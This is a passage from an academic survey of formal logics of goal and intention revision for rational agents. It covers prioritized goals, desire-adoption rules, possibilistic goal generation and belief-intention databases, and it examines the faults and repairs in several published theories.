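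The paper's axioms do not fully achieve this, because a request excludes only paths from situations that the agent believes possible when the request is made. Ana and Ben both make their requests while the robot believes that there is no notice and that the lab is open. When the robot reads the notice, it comes to believe other situations possible, and neither request excludes any path from them. Both requests therefore pass the consistency test but have no effect. The robot then has no goal about three o'clock, and it still has none when the door opens. The third theorem needs its condition about new possibilities for the same reason.

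A simple repair is to let each request exclude unsuitable paths from every situation with the right action history, whether or not the agent believes that situation possible. Beliefs would then be used only when the agent selects its goals. With this change, the robot behaves as the table shows.

The paper also sketches how the agent could handle goals it believes it has achieved. A request would be live only while the agent believes that the requested condition has been false ever since the last request for it, and the agent would choose only among live requests. If the robot delivered a parcel and then learned that it was the wrong one, the delivery request would become live again, and the robot could go back for the right parcel.

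### Why some goals need endless paths

Finite paths are adequate for goals such as being in the lab at three, but they cause problems for maintenance goals, which require something to stay true. Suppose the robot must never let its battery run flat, and it knows that the battery will be flat tomorrow whatever it does. The goal is impossible, but it would count as consistent with what the robot knows, because the battery never runs flat on a finite path that stops tonight.

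Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, define a path as an infinite sequence of situations, where each situation results from performing a possible action in the one before. The formula ◇Φ is true on a path if Φ is true in at least one situation on it, and □Φ is true if Φ is true in all of them. Because paths are infinite, no path can satisfy a goal of the form □Φ, such as "the battery never runs flat", by ending early. The definition assumes that some action is always possible, which is a mild assumption if waiting counts as an action.

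### A separate set of paths for each priority

The agent in this theory has a list of prioritized goals, one at each level, with level 0 the highest priority. They may conflict with one another or be impossible, so they are close to what other theories call desires. If the agent wants several things equally, it can combine them into one goal, but then it must pursue all of them or none.

Each level has its own accessibility relation. G(p, n, s) means that path p satisfies the level n goal and starts from a situation with the same history of actions as s. The agent has φ as a prioritized goal at level n if φ is true on all of these paths:

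PGoal(φ, n, s) ≝ ∀p [G(p, n, s) → φ(p)]

G takes no account of what the agent knows about its situation. Knowledge comes in at the next step, which removes every path that starts from a situation the agent has ruled out. The paths that remain are called realistic:

GR(p, n, s) ≝ G(p, n, s) ∧ ∃s′ [Starts(p, s′) ∧ K(s′, s)]

The repair to the record of requests required this arrangement. The agent's wants cover every situation with the right history, and its knowledge is applied as a separate filter.

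The agent then works through the levels from the top, starting with all the paths that begin in a situation it thinks possible. At each level, if any paths in its current set are also realistic paths for that level, it keeps only those, and the level is active. Otherwise, it leaves the set unchanged, and the level is inactive. A level can be inactive because the agent knows its goal is impossible, or because the goal conflicts with the active goals above it.

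Khan's thesis defines a chosen goal as a formula that is true on every path left after all the levels have been considered. The 2010 paper instead requires the formula to be true on every path left at each level, which is too strict. At level 0 the agent has taken only its first goal into account, so a goal from level 2 would almost never qualify.

Some chosen goals do not come from any one level. If the agent has chosen to be rich and also chosen to be happy, then being both is a chosen goal too, and so is anything the agent knows to be inevitable. Khan and Lespérance therefore define a primary chosen goal as a prioritized goal at an active level. In this example, being rich and being happy are each primary, but their conjunction is not. The distinction also keeps many known side effects of a goal from counting as things the agent is trying to bring about.

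### Rich, qualified or happy

The main example in both works is an agent that has three goals and then goes bankrupt. In order of priority, the goals are always to be rich, to get a PhD eventually, and always to be happy. Before the bankruptcy, each goal is possible by itself. The agent knows that it could always be both rich and happy, but that getting a PhD is incompatible with either of those goals.

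| Level | Prioritized goal | Before bankruptcy | After bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always rich | active | inactive, because it is impossible |
| 1 | PhD eventually | inactive, because it conflicts with level 0 | active |
| 2 | always happy | active | inactive, because it conflicts with level 1 |

Before the bankruptcy, level 0 leaves only the paths on which the agent is always rich. None of these includes a PhD, so the agent skips level 1. The agent is always happy on some of them, so level 2 narrows the set further, and the agent chooses to be rich and happy. After the bankruptcy, no realistic path satisfies level 0. The agent skips that level and keeps the paths that lead to a PhD, but it is not always happy on any of them.

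The agent gives up on happiness because a goal it ranks higher has become available, even though the bankruptcy did not make happiness impossible. Whether a rational agent should drop a chosen goal so readily is disputed, and Khan also develops a variant of the theory in which the agent keeps it.

A single event can also bring back several goals at once. Khan describes a travel agent program working for a client named Anika. Her first choice for a week's holiday is the Maldives, provided she can pay with her air miles. Her second is the Florida Keys and her third is Varadero in Cuba. Her lowest-priority goal is to visit her best friend, who lives in the Keys. At first the program chooses only the Maldives trip, which needs 8,600 of Anika's 9,000 miles. If the airline then stopped accepting miles for the Maldives until after the holiday, the Maldives goal, at level 0, would become inactive.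 The Keys trip would become a chosen goal, and so would the visit to her friend, which had conflicted with the Maldives trip. Cuba would stay inactive.

These reactivated goals differ from the robot's lab goal. Khan and Lespérance also require knowledge to be true, so a goal the agent knows to be impossible stays impossible. The goals that return were possible all along, but a higher-priority goal had blocked them.

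### Adopting, dropping and carrying goals forward

Two special actions change the list of goals directly. The action adopt(φ, n) inserts φ at level n and moves the goals at that level and below down by one. The agent can perform it only if φ is not already a prioritized goal at any level. The earlier version, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, put every new goal at the bottom. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that, as a result, when two goals conflict and no higher-priority goal rules either one out, the agent pursues whichever it adopted first.

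The action drop(φ) replaces every goal that implies φ with a trivial one, which every path with the right history satisfies. This can remove more than the agent intended. If the goal at one level is to be in the lab at three carrying a parcel, dropping "in the lab at three" also removes the goal of carrying the parcel.

Every other action updates the goals in a step called progression. When the agent performs an action a, the theory keeps, at each level, only the paths on which a comes next and removes their first step. For example, if a robot's goal is to charge its battery next and then water the plants, its goal after charging is to water them next. If the robot wants to meet either Ana or Ben, and an event makes it impossible to meet Ana, its goal becomes to meet Ben. These cases need no separate rules because they follow from treating a goal as a set of paths.

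Progression can also leave a level with no paths, which can prevent the agent from adopting new goals. If going bankrupt always ends the agent's wealth, then there is no path on which it goes bankrupt next and is always rich. Level 0 is therefore empty after the bankruptcy, so by the definition of PGoal every formula is a prioritized goal there. The agent cannot adopt a formula that is already a prioritized goal, so it cannot adopt anything. It can adopt goals again if it drops the goal of being rich, which makes level 0 trivial. The fault would also disappear if the condition on adoption ignored empty levels.

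### What the theory guarantees

Khan's thesis contains counterparts, with full proofs, of most of the results in the 2010 paper. One is that the agent's chosen goals are always consistent. If all its prioritized goals turn out to be impossible, the agent chooses only what it knows to be inevitable. A related result is that the agent never chooses a goal it knows to be impossible.

The consistency result can fail because the thesis allows infinitely many levels. Suppose that at level 0 the agent wants a lamp to come on eventually, at level 1 it wants the lamp to stay off for one step, at level 2 for two steps, and so on. Every level is active, since the lamp can always come on later. But no path satisfies all the levels together, so no path is left and every formula counts as a chosen goal. The error in the proof is the inference that if no path survives all the levels, then no path survives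 level 0. The result holds if there are only finitely many substantive goals, a restriction the thesis does not state.

After adopt(φ, n), φ is always a prioritized goal at level n. It is also a primary chosen goal if the goals chosen at the levels above n leave open a path on which the agent adopts φ next and φ is then true. It then displaces any conflicting goals at lower levels. If φ conflicts with a goal chosen at a higher level, it stays a prioritized goal but is not yet chosen.

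The result on dropping is weaker. After drop(φ), the agent no longer has what remains of φ as a prioritized goal at the level where it had φ, unless what remains has become inevitable. It may still have φ as a chosen goal, because φ can follow from goals at several levels combined. Suppose the robot wants to be in the lab or the lobby at three, and at another level it wants to stay out of the lobby. Neither goal alone implies being in the lab, so dropping "in the lab at three" leaves both unchanged, and the robot still goes to the lab.

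Khan and Lespérance also prove that chosen achievement goals persist under certain conditions. If ◇Φ is a chosen goal and the agent performs an action, ◇Φ is still a chosen goal afterwards provided that:

- ◇Φ is all that the agent wants at some level n;
- the agent knows, before the action, that Φ is not yet true;
- the action does not drop any goal, and does not adopt one at level n or above;
- after the action, the goals chosen above level n are still compatible with ◇Φ.

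The first condition is needed because a level can become inactive as a whole. If the agent wants both ◇Φ and something else at level n, and the other thing becomes impossible, ◇Φ becomes inactive too. The ban on dropping any goal is stricter than necessary. Khan believes that dropping an unrelated goal makes no difference, but leaves the proof for later.

The last condition matters most. In the example, being happy fails it after the bankruptcy because getting a PhD has become a chosen goal at a higher level. The theorem therefore ensures that lower goals and irrelevant events don't displace a goal, but a higher goal that becomes possible still can. By contrast, a theory of commitment in Bratman's sense would give the agent some reason to continue with what it had already chosen.

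### Goals that serve other goals

An agent usually pursues a goal by adopting further goals as means to it. If the robot gives up on delivering a parcel, it should also give up on fetching a trolley for it. But if it gives up on the trolley, it may still want to deliver the parcel, since it might carry the parcel by hand. A list of separate goals does not capture this asymmetry.

Khan and Lespérance capture it by storing each subgoal together with its parent. When the agent adopts ψ as a means to φ, the theory leaves φ where it is and adds a level for the conjunction of the parent level's goal and ψ. In the running example, the agent adopts working hard as a means to being rich, then adopts being energetic as a means to working hard, and later drops the goal of working hard. The table follows the version in Khan's thesis, and "trivial" marks a level that no longer constrains the agent.

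| Level | At first | With both subgoals | After dropping "always work hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rich | rich | rich |
| 1 | PhD | rich and hard-working | trivial |
| 2 | happy | rich, hard-working and energetic | trivial |
| 3 | trivial | PhD | PhD |
| 4 | trivial | happy | happy |

Dropping a goal clears every level that implies it. When the agent drops the goal of working hard, it clears levels 1 and 2, so it also loses the goal of being energetic, which depended on working hard. Level 0 does not imply working hard, so the agent still wants to be rich. Dropping the goal of being rich would have cleared all three levels. Likewise, when a parent goal becomes impossible, every level that contains it becomes impossible too, so its subgoals become inactive along with it.

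In the 2009 version, the new level goes at the bottom of the list, so medium-priority goals can block the means to a high-priority one. Khan's thesis puts the new level directly below the parent goal, on the grounds that a means should have about the same priority as its end. If several levels imply the parent goal, the new level goes directly below the highest of them.

An agent cannot adopt a subgoal that is already on its list, so one subgoal cannot serve two parent goals. Suppose hard work would help the agent both to be rich and to get a PhD. If the agent adopts hard work in order to be rich and then drops that goal, hard work disappears from the list too, even though it would still help with the PhD. The agent would have to adopt it again for the PhD.

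The theory also keeps subgoals that luck has made unnecessary. If Ben carries the parcel to its destination, the robot still has the goal of fetching the trolley, because progression removes only the part of the conjunction that has come true. Khan suggests adding a requirement that the parent goal not come about before the subgoal. Ben's help would then make the whole conjunction impossible, so the robot would not fetch the trolley. This works for achievement goals, but he leaves the general case open.

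Khan argues that an agent with subgoals needs some record of which goals serve which, in addition to a single ranking of worlds like those used for belief revision. Suppose an agent ranks worlds where it is rich and works hard first, worlds where it is rich without working hard second, and worlds where it is not rich last. Khan shows that if the agent gives up on being rich by the standard way of contracting such a ranking, it still ranks being rich without hard work below every other combination, although hard work was only a means to being rich. He argues that no single contraction operation can treat parent goals, subgoals and ordinary goals correctly.

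### Limits of choosing afresh

The two approaches handle different parts of the robot example. Shapiro and Brewka allow for mistaken beliefs but only for finite paths, and their record of requests needs repair before a goal can return. Khan and Lespérance allow for endless goals and keep what the agent wants separate from what it knows, but they model only knowledge, not belief. They expect much of their theory to carry over to belief and leave that extension for later. Keeping goals separate should help, because a change of belief would alter which paths are realistic but not the stored goals.

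Both theories use a weak test of whether goals are compatible. The goals need only all come true on some path from some situation the agent thinks possible. The path may depend on luck or on other people, and the agent need not know which actions would lead to it. A robot could choose the goal of being in a locked lab merely because a passer-by with a key might open the door. The goals an agent selects this way are consistent, but it may lack the means to achieve them.

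Even this weak test can require a lot of computation, because the agent must repeat it for each goal after every event, each time determining whether any possible course of events satisfies a whole set of goals. Khan and Lespérance describe their agent as an idealization. They do not identify a restricted form of the logic in which the reasoning would be tractable, and they concede that an agent may waste resources by optimizing its goals at every step. They defend the idealization by arguing that one needs a clear account of ideal rationality before one can judge which compromises a more limited agent makes.

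Khan and Lespérance later applied the theory to agent programming in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*. They explain that existing languages based on beliefs, desires and intentions save effort by ignoring the agent's other intentions when selecting a plan, so the new plan may conflict with them. Their language keeps the agent's chosen goals and plans consistent with one another. The version in Khan's thesis uses the variant of the theory in which the agent keeps its chosen goals, partly because programmers would find it hard to predict an agent that reconsidered everything after each event.

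## Goals derived from beliefs and desires by rules

A record of requests contains what Ana wants, but not why she wants it. Suppose she asked the robot to be in the lab at three to greet a visitor. If the robot learns that the visitor is not coming, its record stays the same, and it goes to the lab anyway unless Ana remembers to cancel. A ranked list of goals also leaves out the reasons for them. In *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008) make a similar complaint, that the agent in the request-based account makes no general use of its own beliefs and desires when it updates its goals. They use rules to derive desires from beliefs and other desires, and then select goals from the result, so a goal should disappear when the reasons for it no longer hold.

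### The beliefs that support a goal

Castelfranchi (1996), in *Reasons*, argued that agents revise their goals when the beliefs supporting those goals change. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, turn this into the postulate that an agent cannot activate, keep, prefer or pursue a goal without relevant beliefs to ground it, although those beliefs may be implicit. They divide the process from desire to intention into four stages, each with its own kinds of belief.

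| Stage | Beliefs that help the goal | Beliefs that block it | What the goal becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | something has triggered the goal, or a condition attached to it holds | none | active goal (a desire) |
| Evaluation | none | it is already true, will come true by itself, or is impossible | pursuable goal |
| Deliberation | it is valuable or urgent | it costs too much, or is incompatible with a preferred goal | chosen goal |
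| Checking | some action is a means to it | the agent lacks the skill, or the circumstances are wrong | executive goal |

Goals can be incompatible in several ways. Some, such as being in the lab and being in the lobby at three, cannot both be achieved, while others, such as two errands on one battery charge, only compete for resources. The robot also has no reason to take both the stairs and the lift, since either would get it to the same floor.

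At the evaluation stage, only the absence of certain beliefs matters. The robot can pursue Ana's goal as long as it does not believe that it can't get into the lab, even if it doesn't believe that it can. When it reads the notice, the goal drops back from pursuable to active, but Ana's request still gives the robot a reason to want it.

Bratman treats intention as a basic state of mind alongside belief and desire, whereas Paglieri and Castelfranchi define it in terms of beliefs and goals. An agent intends p for the future if p and doing some action A are both chosen goals, and the agent believes that A is a means to p. If the agent intends to act now, A must also have passed the checking stage. Paglieri and Castelfranchi argue that this account explains why people are slow to drop intentions, but they also list that problem under future work. They leave open whether the stages have a fixed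 order, since people sometimes plan before they decide, and whether emotions can activate a goal without any belief. The model is a classification and includes no procedure for computing what changes when a belief changes. A proposal in the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016) aims to formalize the model in terms of arguments.

### Rules for adopting desires

da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Amgoud (2006), in *Goal revision for a rational agent*, and da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2007), in *A belief-desire framework for goal revision*, offer a simpler model that does say what changes. As Khan and Lespérance restate it, the agent's state is a triple S = ⟨σ, γ, R_D⟩, where σ contains its beliefs, γ its desires and R_D its desire-adoption rules. A rule has this form:

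b₁ ∧ … ∧ bₙ ∧ d₁ ∧ … ∧ dₘ ⇒ d

It means that if the agent believes all the b's and desires all the d's on the left, it also desires d. A rule is active when the agent's present beliefs and desires entail its left side. For example, the robot might have three rules:

- visitorDue ⇒ greetVisitor
- badgeNeeded ∧ greetVisitor ⇒ fetchBadge
- plantsDry ⇒ waterPlants

Suppose the robot believes that a visitor is due, that visitors need badges and that the plants are dry. It then wants to greet the visitor, fetch a badge and water the plants, and it pursues all three desires because they are compatible. When it learns that the visitor is not coming, it revises its beliefs and removes every desire that no active rule supports. It stops wanting to greet the visitor, which deactivates the second rule, so it also stops wanting to fetch a badge, even though it still believes that visitors need them. Because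 the robot selects its goals from its desires, it drops both goals too, but it still waters the plants. A new belief can also activate a rule and add a desire.

When the agent adopts a new desire d, it instead adds the rule ⊤ ⇒ d, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. This rule is active whatever the agent believes, so no later news can remove the desire. If the robot treated Ana's request this way, her cancellation would have no effect. The rule "if Ana wants me in the lab at three, I want to be there" would work better, because her request and her cancellation would then both be news about what she wants. With a similar rule for Ben, the robot would keep the goal if both had asked for the lab and only Ana cancelled, whereas with the 2007 record of requests it would have lost the goal.

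If an agent drops a desire only when no active rule supports it, two desires can sustain each other. Suppose a visit makes the robot want a tidy lab. As long as it believes that the lab is cluttered, wanting a tidy lab makes it want new shelves, and wanting new shelves makes it want a tidy lab. After the visitor cancels, each desire still activates the rule that supports the other, so the robot keeps both without any outside reason. The procedure that da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi published in 2008 has the same fault because it starts from the agent's old desires. Their 2010 procedure avoids it by starting with no desires and recomputing the whole set.

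The agent may also have to choose which belief to give up, and its choice affects which goals it can still pursue. *The role of goals in belief selection* describes a politician who believes that a liberal policy lowers unemployment, that government spending lowers it too, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Someone he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He must now stop believing either that the policy lowers unemployment or that lower unemployment wins elections. The paper recommends giving up the belief about the policy, because he can then still try to win through spending, and if lower unemployment does not win elections, he had no chance anyway. This differs from wishful thinking, since he would like the liberal policy to work. However, this reasoning assumes that trying in vain does no harm.

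### Five postulates for choosing goals

Because desires can conflict, the framework needs a function I that selects the goals the agent will pursue. In *Towards a framework for goal revision*, Pereira and Tettamanzi (2006) want this function to guarantee that the goals are consistent and satisfy the agent as far as possible. The function uses a preference ranking in which x ⪰ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y, where x and y can be single desires or sets of desires. A set of goals is feasible if its members are consistent with one another and possible to achieve. S_d is the agent's state after it adopts a new desire d.

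| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | I(S) is feasible. | The agent's goals are consistent and possible. |
| I2 | If γ′ ⊆ γ and γ′ is feasible, then I(S) ⪰ γ′. | The agent likes its goals at least as much as any other feasible set of its desires. |
| I3 | If d is consistent with I(S), then d ∈ I(S_d). | The agent takes up a new desire that fits with its goals. |
| I4 | If d is inconsistent with I(S), and i ⪰ d for some i ∈ I(S) that conflicts with d, then I(S_d) = I(S). | One conflicting goal that ranks at least as high as the new desire is enough to keep it out. |
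| I5 | If d is inconsistent with I(S), and d ⪰ i for every i ∈ I(S) that conflicts with d, then d ∈ I(S_d) and every such i ∉ I(S_d). | A new desire that ranks at least as high as every conflicting goal replaces them. |

Suppose the robot has chosen Ana's goal of being in the lab at three, and Ben then asks it to be in the lobby at the same time. The robot's resulting goal depends on how it ranks the two requests.

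| Preference | What the postulates require |
|---|---|
| It prefers the lab. | By I4, it keeps the lab goal. |
| It prefers the lobby. | By I5, it takes up the lobby goal and gives up the lab. |
| It likes them equally. | I4 requires it to keep the lab goal, and I5 requires it to give that goal up. |
| It cannot compare them. | I4 and I5 do not apply, and neither choice satisfies I2. |

No selection function can satisfy both I4 and I5 if the ranking allows ties between conflicting goals, because the two postulates contradict each other in a tie. The simplest repair is to require strict preference in one of them. If I5 requires strict preference, the robot keeps its old goal in a tie, and if I4 does, the robot switches to the new one.

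I5 also gives a strange result when goals conflict only as a group. Suppose the robot has enough battery for only two errands and has chosen two urgent ones, and then someone asks it to run a trivial third. The new errand is inconsistent with the two chosen ones together but conflicts with neither alone, so I4 does not apply. The condition of I5 holds automatically because there are no individually conflicting goals to compare, so the robot must take the trivial errand and drop an urgent one. To avoid this, "conflicts with" would also have to cover goals that only help to cause a conflict.

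Combining the postulates with the rules creates another difficulty. Suppose the robot prefers the lab, but Ben's request also activates a rule that makes it want to fetch a trolley for use in the lobby. Under I4, its goals should not change. But fetching a trolley is compatible with being in the lab at three, so if the robot prefers to satisfy more of its desires, I2 requires it to fetch one for a trip it will not make. The rules make the desire for the trolley depend on the desire to be in the lobby, but not on whether the robot has chosen to go there. Khan and Lespérance's method of storing a subgoal with its parent avoids this, because the trolley goal would stay inactive along with the lobby goal.

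### Khan and Lespérance's test of the postulates

In 2010, Khan and Lespérance compared these postulates, the only ones they knew of for goal change, with their own model of ranked goals. They proved that chosen goals are consistent and never known to be impossible, which gives I1. They also proved I3, since their agent chooses any newly adopted goal that is compatible with those it has already chosen. I2 caused no difficulty because they list all goals in a single order.

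They proved only part of I5, that the agent chooses a new goal that conflicts only with lower-ranked ones. They did not prove that the agent then gives up the lower goals, although they expected both this and I4 to hold. They seem right about I4, except for goals that the act of adoption itself disturbs, such as the goal of doing something else next. If an active goal higher on the list rules out the new one, the new goal's level is inactive and leaves everything below it unchanged. I5 is more doubtful, because in the three-errands example their agent would place the trivial errand at the bottom and leave it inactive, whereas I5, taken literally, requires the agent to run it.

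Khan's 2018 thesis treats the optimizing agent of the 2010 model and the variant that keeps its chosen goals separately, proving results about how each adopts and drops goals. The variant does not make the exchange that I5 requires, so I5 excludes a kind of agent that Khan considers rational enough to base a programming language on.

Khan and Lespérance object more strongly to how the framework decides whether goals are compatible. It checks whether the plans for them are consistent in ordinary propositional logic, which has no account of time or of actions, their preconditions and their effects. Being in the lab and being in the lobby therefore look incompatible, although the robot can visit one at two o'clock and the other at three. Conversely, two plans can be consistent in this logic even though the first uses up the battery that the second needs. An author could write times and battery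 levels into the sentences, but would then have to supply by hand what could be derived from a theory of action. Khan and Lespérance think the postulates are sound if "consistent" means that there is a path on which all the goals come true.

### Degrees of trust, belief and desire

The rules so far either apply fully or not at all. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi give the example of a buyer who wants a house with a garden, near the centre of town and away from any airport. An ordinary rule rejects a house near an airport even if the buyer cares mostly about the garden. It also treats a rumour about the garden the same as a survey. Their 2008 version therefore lets the agent trust each source to a degree between 0 and 1, and rank a rule's conditions by importance. The rule uses only conditions that no other condition outranks and that the agent believes strongly enough for the desire in question.

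Ignoring the other conditions can be dangerous. In another of their examples, a surgeon wants to operate if the patient is in danger of death, not allergic to anaesthesia, not extremely anaemic and not a child. Danger and allergy are equally important to her, and she relies only on information she trusts completely. A nurse whom she trusts to degree 0.8 reports an allergy. The rule then ignores the allergy condition and considers only the danger, so she wants to operate to degree 1. They defend this because the patient would die without surgery. But by their definitions, she would want to operate just as strongly if she trusted the nurse completely, because her belief that the patient has no allergy would then have degree 0, which is still too low for the rule to consider.

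In 2010 da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, used possibility theory instead, which grades how possible each world is from 0 to 1. The agent believes a sentence φ to a degree that depends on the most possible world where φ is false:

B(φ) = 1 − max{π(w) : φ is false in w}

Here π(w) is how possible the agent considers world w. If the most possible world where φ is false has possibility 0.25, the agent believes φ to degree 0.75. A rule is as active as the weakest of its belief and desire conditions.

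Their example is a researcher, Dr. Gent, who has submitted a conference paper with a co-author, Dr. Flaky, who has promised to present it. The programme chair, whom Gent trusts fully, tells him the conference has accepted the paper. Flaky then says he can't go, but he often changes his mind, so Gent trusts this only to degree 0.75.

| If Gent believes or wants this | he wants this | Degree |
|---|---|---|
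| The conference has accepted the paper (1). | to pay the registration fee | 1 |
| The conference has accepted the paper, and Flaky can't go (0.75). | to present the paper himself | min(1, 0.75) = 0.75 |
| The conference has accepted the paper (1), and he wants to present it (0.75). | to have a plane ticket and a hotel room | min(1, 0.75) = 0.75 |

To choose goals, the agent finds the highest level of possibility at which it can satisfy any of its desires, then picks the most desirable option at that level. Gent chooses only to pay the fee. According to the paper, the trip is less urgent because Flaky might change his mind again.

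Presenting the paper is fully possible and compatible with paying, but the method leaves it out because adding it cannot raise the score of a goal set that already scores 1, and the algorithm settles ties in favour of the least specific goal. If Gent trusted Flaky completely, all three desires would have degree 1, and the algorithm would choose the goal of satisfying at least one of them. More certain news would leave him with a weaker goal, which he could achieve without paying the fee. The method also violates I3, since it can leave out a new desire that is compatible with the agent's goals.

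It also works through every possible world, and the number of worlds doubles with each new proposition. Pereira and Tettamanzi later proposed an algorithm that works directly on formulas to make an efficient implementation possible.

### Goals may go beyond beliefs but not contradict them

The 2010 paper's main theorems concern a principle that Bratman proposed for intentions. It is irrational to intend to do something while believing you will not do it, but rational to intend it without believing you will. Rao and Georgeff extended this to goals. The robot may have the goal of reaching the lab by three if it is unsure whether it will, but not if it believes it won't.

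Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi prove a graded version. Let γ* be the level of possibility at which the agent chose its goals. Then for any chosen goal φ:

B(¬φ) ≤ 1 − γ*

This holds because φ must be possible to at least degree γ*, and the agent believes ¬φ to a degree equal to 1 minus the possibility of φ. Gent chose at level 1, so he does not believe to any degree that he will fail to pay. The guarantee is weaker when γ* is low. If γ* is 0.1, the agent may adopt a goal that it believes to degree 0.9 will not come about. They also prove that an agent can have a goal without believing that it will come about, which is the other half of Rao and Georgeff's requirement.

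Two further results separate goals from beliefs more sharply in the possibilistic theory than in Cohen and Levesque's, where a walker who believes she will get wet counts as choosing to get wet. First, an agent never has to adopt something as a goal just because it believes it, however strongly. Second, an agent need not adopt the expected consequences of a goal as goals. It can have the goal of getting a tooth fixed and be certain that this will hurt, without having the pain as a goal.

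## Intentions stored with beliefs and revised by postulates

Rules of this kind produce goals, but they do not schedule the actions that achieve them. If the robot has chosen to greet a visitor at three, it also has to fetch the badge before then and avoid promising that hour to somebody else. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham treats this as a database management problem. A planner decides what the agent will do and passes its decisions to the database, along with anything it has learned. The database stores the beliefs and intentions and must keep them consistent with each other. The theory does not specify how the planner makes its decisions.

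An intention in this setting is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do action a at time t. Each action has preconditions, which make it possible, and postconditions, which are true once the agent has done it. For example, buying food requires money and results in having food. Van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions* (2016), list Shoham's conditions on the database:

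- The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- The agent intends at most one action at any given time.
- If the agent intends two actions in a row, the postconditions of the first do not contradict the preconditions of the second.
- The agent does not believe that the preconditions of an intended action will be false.
- The agent believes that the postconditions of an intended action will be true.

The last two conditions treat preconditions and postconditions differently. A traveller who intends to take tomorrow's train to Paris must not believe that it is sold out, but she need not believe that there are seats left. She does believe that she will be in Paris, so she can plan dinner there. Shoham defends this optimism on the grounds that planners often add an action first and work out later how to make it possible. Bratman required more of agents, who also had to settle on the means to what they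 intend.

Shoham later developed these ideas with Jacob Banks and the behavioural economist Dan Ariely in a calendar application called Timeful. Google bought the company in 2015, and Shoham sees a direct link between its success and the 2009 paper.

### Beliefs that depend on the agent's plans

An agent that believes its plans will succeed can lose its reason for having them. Drew McDermott illustrated this problem in 1982 with a scene from melodrama. Nell is tied to a railway track, and a train is coming. Dudley believes the train will crush her, so he plans to move her. Because he expects the plan to work, he stops believing that she will be crushed. He then has no reason for the plan and drops it, so he believes again that she will be crushed, and the cycle repeats.

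Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007), avoid the Little Nell problem by separating strong beliefs, which do not depend on what the agent is going to do, from weak beliefs, which assume that the agent carries out its intentions. Dudley strongly believes that the train will crush Nell unless he moves her, and weakly believes that she will be safe. If he plans only from his strong beliefs, forming the plan does not remove the reason for it.

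Logicians had given intention revision little attention before this work. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) describe its treatment of the problem as essentially algorithmic. It specifies how to revise intentions but, unlike AGM's theory of belief revision, gives no postulates that characterise acceptable revisions.

In the version that van Zee and colleagues published in 2020, strong beliefs are about what is possible or inevitable. They describe a tree of possible futures, with a branch for each action the agent might take. Intentions narrow the tree to the paths on which the agent does what it intends. If SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions and do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at time t, the weak beliefs are:

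WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

Suppose the household robot Bobby intends to buy food at noon. It strongly believes that it can buy food then, and weakly believes that it will have food at one o'clock. If Bobby drops the intention, it also loses the weak belief and anything that followed from that belief. Shoham's informal sketch handled such cases by labelling each belief that depended on an intention and withdrawing the belief when the intention was dropped. With the definition above, the database only has to recompute the weak beliefs.

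The definition keeps Shoham's optimism. In this logic, a precondition guarantees that the agent can do the action, but the agent may also do the action on a path where the precondition is false. Bobby therefore weakly believes that it will have food, but not that it will have the money to pay for it. This suits a planner that has yet to find the money, but it is less convincing for the traveller, who could hardly arrive in Paris by train without having got a ticket. Van Zee and colleagues raise this case and compare assumptions like having a ticket to the presuppositions of a sentence, which are also hard to define.

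### The first postulates and their faults

Icard, Pacuit and Shoham (2010), in *Joint Revision of Beliefs and Intention*, turned the proposal into a formal theory. They proposed four postulates for adding an intention. The resulting intentions must be coherent with the agent's beliefs. The agent must adopt the new intention if that intention is coherent by itself. If it also fits with all the old intentions, the agent keeps them all. Finally, the agent adopts nothing except the new intention. In their definition, intentions are coherent if the preconditions of all the intended actions are true on some possible path:

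◇ ⋀₍ₐ,ₜ₎∈I pre(a)ₜ

Here ◇ means "on some path that shares the actual history up to now", and pre(a)ₜ means that the preconditions of a hold at time t. Icard and colleagues also gave axioms for the logic and stated a representation theorem.

The axioms turned out to be wrong. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, found a counterexample to this one:

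pre(a)ₜ → ◇do(a)ₜ

The axiom is meant to express that an agent can do an action whose preconditions hold. Suppose the robot could have entered the lab at three but went to the lobby instead. At four, it is still true that the preconditions for entering held at three. But the robot is in the lobby at three on every path that shares its history up to four, so it is no longer possible that the robot entered the lab then. The axiom fails because ◇ refers to the moment of evaluation, not the moment of choice.

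Changing the axioms alone would not have been enough. Take, for every moment past and future, one sentence saying that a lamp is on then and another saying that it is possible that the lamp is off then. These sentences cannot all be true, because whether the lamp is on now is already settled. But any finite number of them can be true together at a moment earlier than all the times they mention. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the whole set. Van Zee and colleagues therefore changed the language by attaching a time to the possibility operator. The corrected axiom, pre(a)ₜ → ◇ₜdo(a)ₜ, refers to what was possible at t.

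The test for coherence had a more practical fault, which van Zee and Doder illustrate with a researcher in Luxembourg. He can afford to attend a conference in New York in July or one in The Hague in August, but not both. Suppose he intends to attend both. On one possible path, he has the money for New York in July but stays at home, so he still has the money for The Hague in August. The preconditions of both trips hold on this path, so his intentions pass the test, even though no possible path includes both trips.

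The 2015 paper proposed a stricter test, which required the preconditions to be consistent with both the agent's beliefs and the expected results of its actions. The test was still too weak, because the preconditions of two separate actions do not determine whether the agent can do one after the other.

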